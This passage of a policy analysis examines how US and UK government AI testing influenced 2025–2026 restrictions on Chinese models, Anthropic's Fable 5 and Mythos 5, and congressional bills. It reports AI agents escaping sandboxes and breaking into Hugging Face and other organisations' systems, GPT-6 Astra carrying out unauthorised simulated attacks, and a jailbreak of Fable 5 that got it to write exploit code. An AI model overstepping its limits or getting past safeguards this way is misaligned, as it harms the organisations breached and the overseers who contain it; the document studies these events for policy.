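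Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July, and AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They found K3 well below the best American models at hacking but above GLM-5.2. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

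The institutes also tested K3 on a mock company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. But the mock network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

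An American law could restrict who uses K3 in the United States, though it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the model. American officials have generally approached Chinese models by restricting who uses them.

### Which restrictions came after the tests

| Date | Restriction or test | Link to CAISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Federal agencies and states ban DeepSeek from government devices | No link |
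| February 2025 | Gottheimer and LaHood back a federal ban | Bill, earlier than the findings |
| June 2025 | Members of both houses introduce the No Adversarial AI Act | Bill, earlier than the findings |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes its DeepSeek evaluation | Test |
| 18 December 2025 | Annual defence act, with a restriction on DeepSeek | Plausible |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI publishes its V4 Pro evaluation | Test |
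| 17 and 23 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations | Tests |
| 24 July 2026 | Homeland Security orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek | No link for the main ban, plausible for products built on DeepSeek |

The defence authorisation act became law on 18 December 2025, according to LexBlog, eleven weeks after CAISI's DeepSeek report. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) cites TechCrunch's description of a December 2025 law aimed at DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. A model that outsiders can easily hijack is a risk on such systems, so CAISI's report could plausibly have contributed to the restriction. But the similar bans Congress had been considering since February explain it at least as well.

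The Homeland Security order is easier to judge because the department gave its reasons. Secretary Markwayne Mullin told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. The order is dated 24 July 2026, although *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives 26 June. The public learned of it only in October. Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models presented "multiple threat vectors". His concerns included servers in China and the Chinese authorities' potential access to sensitive American data, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). Johnson noted that some of Mullin's worries about data collection could also apply to American models.

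CAISI could not have supplied evidence about those servers. For the GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using either company's service, so the tests did not show what DeepSeek does with its customers' data. According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app, among other sources. CAISI is not among the sources Bot Mutiny names.

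Mullin's order named only DeepSeek, which doesn't match CAISI's latest findings either. By late July, CAISI had identified GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 as better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, and K3's safeguards had failed to prevent attempted attacks.

CAISI's work fits better with the part of the order that required agencies to remove other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An American firm can run such a model on American servers and send nothing to China, so the argument about Chinese servers doesn't justify this requirement. A flaw in the model itself might justify it, and Mullin wrote that the models might contain malware or other security vulnerabilities. CAISI's hijacking result is evidence of such a vulnerability, so a link between its testing and this requirement is plausible.

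Mullin acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council and on what the notice calls "affiliated evidence". That evidence may have included CAISI's results, but the council's process does not require a test of an AI model. The first order under the same 2018 law, in September 2025, excluded the software company Acronis, as Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) reports.

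Officials were also considering wider limits in July 2026. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, linked these to the growing number of American companies turning to Chinese models to cut costs. On 20 July, ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that officials were weighing procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, and described Kimi's rapid rise as the latest catalyst. AISI and CAISI published their K3 results three days later, when Chinese models' low prices and rising ability already had officials' attention.

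### Figures for a decision already made

LaHood's reaction to the September 2025 report is a clear case of symbolic use. He had backed a ban since February, seven months before the report came out, and Axios reported that he hoped the report would "encourage more bipartisan support" for it.

The No Adversarial AI Act also shows little sign of depending on any test result. It would ban or allow models according to who controls them, however well they resist hijacking. Lawmakers who started from CAISI's finding would more naturally have set a hijacking standard for every model that agencies buy. The closest thing in the record is an agreement, listed in NIST's news, between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations during procurement. The agreement sets no standard that developers must meet.

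The government's policy also shaped what CAISI looked for. In April 2025, the House committee accused DeepSeek of censorship. In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In the evaluation that followed, CAISI counted only the Chinese party's narratives, so it could not have revealed a similar bias in American models towards the US government's positions. When the results came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

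### Reasons to trust the measurements

CAISI's figures could be correct even if the question it studied was politically convenient and LaHood would have backed the ban without them. There are good reasons to think that CAISI was measuring real weaknesses.

The best reason to trust CAISI's findings is that they did not always suit the government. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek cost more than a comparable American model, and seven months later it reported that DeepSeek's new model was usually cheaper. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. An agency that only wanted material for a ban could have left these results out. The K3 findings are more credible because a British institute helped produce them. UK AISI also ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it chose as candidates for the leading open-weight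 model.

The figures also strengthened the argument for a ban. In early 2025 its supporters relied mainly on where DeepSeek was based and what its app did with data. Those concerns are serious for someone using the app, but they don't apply to a copy of the model running on an agency's own computers. CAISI gave lawmakers a reason to worry about such copies too. A member of Congress who doubted the case for a ban in February could reasonably have supported one in October.

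There is little sign that many did. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed Senator Bill Cassidy's related bill, on federal contractors' use of AI from countries of concern, as only introduced, though a bill can stall for many reasons.

### The results CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI at first did what the Action Plan had asked. In December 2025 it published political results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI found that in Chinese the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points, which made it as censored as R1-0528. In English the figure was 7 per cent. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so the two reports' scores are not directly comparable.

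The 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contained no such results. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that had investigated DeepSeek, complained to Lutnick in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. Khanna argued that the omission left a critical gap in what the government knew about Chinese AI, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He also asked why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing any assessments, referring to a wider halt that June. He requested answers by 1 September.

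The Action Plan had told CAISI to publish the evaluations only "as appropriate", so the administration could withhold results without openly dropping its own instruction. The institutes also had a practical excuse in the K3 assessment, since the way Moonshot hosted the model before releasing its weights limited what they could run. That doesn't explain the omission from the 21-page GLM-5.2 report, because CAISI had that model's weights.

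The omission is some evidence against the idea that CAISI existed to supply arguments for a ban, because a count of Communist Party talking points was the easiest of its results to use in a speech. The omission also left members of Congress unable to check whether newer Chinese models were more or less censored than the ones they had set out to ban in 2025.

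## April to August 2026: A halt to publication and an export restriction lifted after a test

In June 2026, during a dispute over American models, the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, the halt that Ro Khanna complained about in August. The government also ordered a new classified testing process and effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. The dispute grew out of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

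### What AISI measured in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

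AISI tested the model that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on the 32-step attack on a mock company network that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

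Mythos Preview failed on a second mock network, "Cooling Tower", which AISI built to test attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office-computer sections, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial ones. A month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even AISI's revised estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

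The mock networks had no defenders, as in the later test of Kimi K3, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. But the model's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's lead over other models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

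AISI advised everyone who runs a computer network to install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs. It did not propose a rule for AI developers, and its results did not suggest any particular one.

### Executive Order 14409

CAISI was losing influence within the government, though it might have seemed the obvious body to lead the American response. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

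President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put three other bodies in charge of testing: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. It gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It required them only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and does not mention CAISI.

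The order also called for a threshold for models' hacking ability. If the NSA's director decides that a model is above it, the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

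A test result under this order therefore has no legal consequence for the developer. A company that refuses access to a covered model breaks no rule, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order directed officials to set a threshold for danger, which AISI's scientists had said they could not yet do, but it left the developer to decide whether anything happens when a model crosses it.

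Section 3(c) denies agencies a new licensing power but leaves their existing powers in place, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used that kind of authority against Anthropic.

AISI's April results may have influenced the order's testing provisions, since the results came first and both focus on hacking. But the order doesn't cite any test or name any model. The government also had a more direct source in Anthropic, which was itself warning about Mythos Preview and spent weeks talking with officials while they developed the policy.

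### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's article names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

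There is a reasonable security argument for such a pause. An attacker could use a published score to choose a model, or a detailed account of a failed safeguard to repeat the attack. But CAISI could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest, as AISI had done with Mythos Preview.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should have a leading role in assessing threats to national security. But he argued that outside researchers build on open findings, and that CAISI's public reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He wanted the two agencies to work together, with the NSA operating largely in secret and CAISI in public.

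The press reports did not make clear how far the halt extended, and CAISI was publishing again in July. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the instruction, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI followed on 23 July. Both models were Chinese, so officials may have exempted foreign models from the halt or approved these reports individually. The halt cannot have been a strict ban on results for American models, because the K3 assessment included them for comparison. NIST said the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability.

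AISI also continued to publish findings about American models. In a September study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. If the halt was meant to keep the abilities of American models secret, it could not have worked without Britain's cooperation.

### How a jailbreak became an export restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the day the Journal's report appeared. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of these testers found a universal jailbreak for hacking.

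Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

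Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on Thursday 11 June. Accounts differ on why. Herrera and Nolan's sources described a call about something else, after which officials encouraged Jassy to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A source in Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) said Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

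The government had the NSA check Amazon's findings, and officials then felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. On Friday they demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on several calls that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than a universal one. At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

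Getting from Jassy's call to a legally enforceable order took about a day. By comparison, the stability control rule came about two and a half years after the crash study that supported it.

### What the law required officials to find

Lutnick could act so quickly because the export regulations already allowed it. Under one clause, the Commerce Department may tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Like Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, this is a soft trigger clause, because officials decide whether to use it. But they can send the notice privately to a single company, and the public saw this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

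Freifeld reported for Reuters that the letter warned the models might reach foreign military intelligence. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain how the models would be used for military intelligence. The letter also did not describe the jailbreak. Amazon's result showed that somebody could get past a safeguard, which is only part of what the clause requires. Officials also had to judge who might exploit the weakness and whether that person would gain anything dangerous.

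Lawyers doubted that the clause covered this case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The firm saw a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but knew of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner in every country.

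### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic reran the demonstration on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models in a further test could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

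This is good evidence that the code Amazon obtained was not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was, because someone using the same method on a harder target might have obtained output from Fable that a smaller model could not produce. Anthropic maintained that the method exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but it had a large commercial interest in that conclusion.

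There was no agreed way to settle the disagreement. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, later proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. The table applies the draft criteria to Amazon's finding, using the public accounts.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help well beyond what existing tools offer | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
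| Breadth | One method works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill or effort needed to mount an attack | Unclear: the request was simple, but no attack followed |
| Discoverability | The method is easy to find | Possibly high, because the request was so ordinary |

An official who cared most about the last two rows could reasonably have been more alarmed than Anthropic was. Using the scale, the two sides could at least have seen which point they disagreed on. But they still would not have known what total score justifies withdrawing a product. The same lack of a pass mark limited AISI's earlier results.

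### Grading the restriction

Amazon's finding plausibly led to the restriction. The finding came first, and officials told reporters that it had prompted their action, but there were other reasons to restrict the models. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this when the two discussed the jailbreak.

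The NSA had reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration was also in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that the dispute had played any part.

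The terms of the order fit the worry about China somewhat better than the worry about the jailbreak. The order restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. But officials may have chosen export law only because it let them act by Friday evening, in which case the order's terms are weak evidence of their reasons.

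Even a traced link to Amazon would not show that government testing shaped the order. The main evidence for that is the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said it was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI.

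CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, according to Transformer. But its evaluations apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and met Anthropic's technical staff on the Monday after the order.

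A link between the restriction and CAISI's testing is also plausible, but only barely. Kessler connected the two in his statement, and the testing apparently came first. But he did not describe any finding, and he was defending an order that members of both parties were questioning. CAISI's only publicly known verdict on Fable's original safeguards, which came through Anthropic, was favourable. If CAISI's results contributed to the restriction, they must have concerned something else, such as how well the model could hack without its safeguards.

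### How the restriction ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated for two and a half weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again and told Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

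Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

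On the simplest reading, the government found a fault, the company fixed it, the government's laboratory checked the repair and the restriction ended. A link between CAISI's test and the withdrawal is plausible, because the test came first and examined the safeguard whose failure had reportedly started the dispute. Officials who had publicly treated the jailbreak as a serious danger would also have found it hard to back down without some independent check.

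But Lutnick gave other reasons. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. In a public statement reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the export bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. That evaluation may have drawn on CAISI's work, but the quoted passages do not mention that work.

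CAISI's verdict also does not explain the change well. If the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, their strength cannot be what changed between 12 and 30 June. Only the patch for Amazon's method was new, and it applied to Fable 5, so it does not explain why Lutnick also lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. The patch may have had little practical effect, because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless requests from programmers more often.

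Political pressure explains the lifting of the restriction at least as well as the test does. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Customers had lost a product they depended on, and members of Congress were asking questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, had sued on 23 June to overturn the order. CAISI's test may have been necessary for a deal but not the reason for it.

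### Findings that legislators and courts cannot see

In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that had carried them out (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had judged all the models by the same standard. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

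A legislature would need to answer these questions before writing a general rule. If every leading model can do what Fable did, a law aimed at one company would be pointless, while a law covering all of them might stop ordinary security work. Neither the June letter nor Kessler's testimony contained enough information to show whether they can. A month after the members wrote, Kessler was still defending the order by citing an evaluation whose contents he did not describe.

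Officials kept the finding secret and still used it to issue an order under an old law. Secrecy may even have helped them act quickly, since they did not have to explain the finding to anyone outside the government. But Congress could not use the finding to write a better law. In the terms of the learn-then-regulate argument, the knowledge reached some people with power over AI companies, but not legislators.

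A judge can decide whether remote access counts as an export without seeing any test results, and Legion's claim that the department had exceeded its authority could succeed or fail on that point alone. But a judge would need that evidence to decide whether the risk was real. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit began, which left the court much less to decide.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic could compare Fable with eight other models because it had seen a report it believed to be the basis of the order. The government had offered only a verbal account. If the original finding had come from a classified NSA test instead of a report by Amazon, Anthropic might not have been able to reproduce it, and the outside experts who called the threat overstated would have had much less evidence to assess.

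The same uncertainty affects companies outside the dispute. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the restriction and promised no hearing or appeal. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Other developers could not learn from the letter how serious a jailbreak must be to prompt a restriction, or how effective a repair must be to get one lifted.

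That developer would still have a strong reason to cooperate. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it first to a small group of vetted partners. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. The review process in the June order is formally voluntary, but a company that skips it risks receiving a private letter like the one Anthropic received.

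Secrecy is easier to justify for methods of attack than for the threshold that separates an ordinary model from a dangerous one. If testers learn how to make a model attack power stations, publishing the method would be reckless, and selected legislators can hear the details behind closed doors. But under the June order, the NSA's director also sets the threshold through a classified process. If Congress later wanted to attach a legal duty to that threshold, most members would be voting on it without being able to discuss its basis in public.

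## July to December 2026: Incidents, bills in Congress and the White House accord

During internal testing at OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This gave members of Congress a far more public event to react to than a classified test, three weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls the hack inadvertent and autonomous. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also left test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed more such breaches in September, some involving government websites.

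OpenAI, not a government, was running the July test when the breach happened. Lawmakers already had more than two years of government test results by then, so their response can help show which kind of evidence they used.

### Who cited the breach

Two bills appeared on 23 July, within days of the news. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, with members of both parties. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Law360 reports that the bill's sponsors cited the breach.

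The other was the FRONTIER Act, a much longer bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members of the House. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, includes a statement from each of them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. None of the six mentioned a CAISI or AISI result.

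In August one of the six, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its announcement said the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

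The breach gave Houchin a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, but it influenced the bill less than her statement suggests. She and the same five other members had published a draft seven weeks earlier, on 4 June. That draft already required large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

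Subramanyam's containment language would be a better example. He asked for it because of the breach, and it directly addresses what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act falls in between. Its sponsors cited the breach, but they introduced the bill so quickly that they may have been drafting it already, and California's SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

### Putting CAISI into law

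Of the bills, the AI Security and Innovation Act, also from Obernolte, advanced most easily. It would establish CAISI in statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, so that a commerce secretary could no longer simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June, a month before the breach.

Testing would stay voluntary under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the committee. The centre could make agreements with developers to evaluate their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it could not make or enforce rules. The director "may" publish evaluations, and the section would expire after five years.

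One clause goes further and separates testing from regulation. If a developer gives the centre information for its work, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. For example, if a company gave the centre internal records showing that its safeguards often fail, the centre could help fix the safeguards, but California could not use the records to enforce a safety rule against the company.

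The clause has a sensible purpose, since CAISI depends on companies' consent and they will tell testers more if what they say cannot be used against them. But the argument for testing before regulating was that government would use what it learned to write better rules, and this clause would restrict regulators' use of what developers reveal. It is unclear whether the ban would also cover CAISI's own test results, since the company supplies the model but CAISI produces the score.

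The commerce secretary would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report that includes any new AI abilities that could affect national security. This would be a more reliable route to lawmakers than CAISI has now, though reporting on abilities falls short of proposing a rule.

The House Science Committee argued mainly about money. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee also adopted an amendment from George Whitesides, who later co-chaired the new caucus, under which the centre would assess how far AI systems can do AI research on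 their own.

### Making outside checks compulsory

The FRONTIER Act would require tests and audits, but private organisations would carry them out. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets out three tiers of developer. Developers in all three tiers train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the government.
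- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organisation" that the government has licensed.

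If such an organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, which makes this another soft trigger clause.

The emergency power would fix several faults in the way the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. An order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use an older law to restrict a model for other reasons, as they did in June.

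Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's precautions would have to be adequate to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The bill sets no precise threshold, so two careful assessors could disagree widely about whether a company meets this standard. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and a new under secretary of commerce would decide whether they were good enough, so the government would approve the tests rather than run them.

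CAISI is small, so Congress had some reason to look elsewhere for testers. A licensed assessor would also have a legal right to see records at any time, which CAISI lacks. But the developer would hire and pay the assessor, which would give it some influence over how strict the examination is. To limit that influence, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and would require GAO, the congressional watchdog, to report every year on whether the assessors are independent of the industry.

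Two details of the bill would limit the legal effect of test results. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a finding that a model below the threshold was dangerous could not bring it under the law. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls would also count as a critical safety incident only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exception makes sense, because testers trying to provoke deception would otherwise create an official incident each time they succeeded, but it also means that the developer would not have to report their findings as incidents of this kind.

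Loss of control of a model would count as an incident too, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably have covered the July breach, although the bill does not define loss of control.

Other members of Congress wanted the government to do the testing itself. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so that it could examine how far the models might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Executive Order 14409 had made such access voluntary. But members of Congress would face the same difficulty as under the order, because the NSA does most of its work in secret.

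Gottheimer also introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems. The bill fits CAISI's July findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 better than the order against DeepSeek did, because it covers all Chinese open-weight models. But he had been trying to ban DeepSeek from government devices since February 2025, before CAISI had tested any Chinese model.

Senators were meanwhile discussing how to put the burden of proof on the companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that, under a "duty of care", the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the law would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state rules.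 Under such a duty, the government would not need to show that a model is dangerous before acting, which suits testers who can find faults but cannot certify safety.

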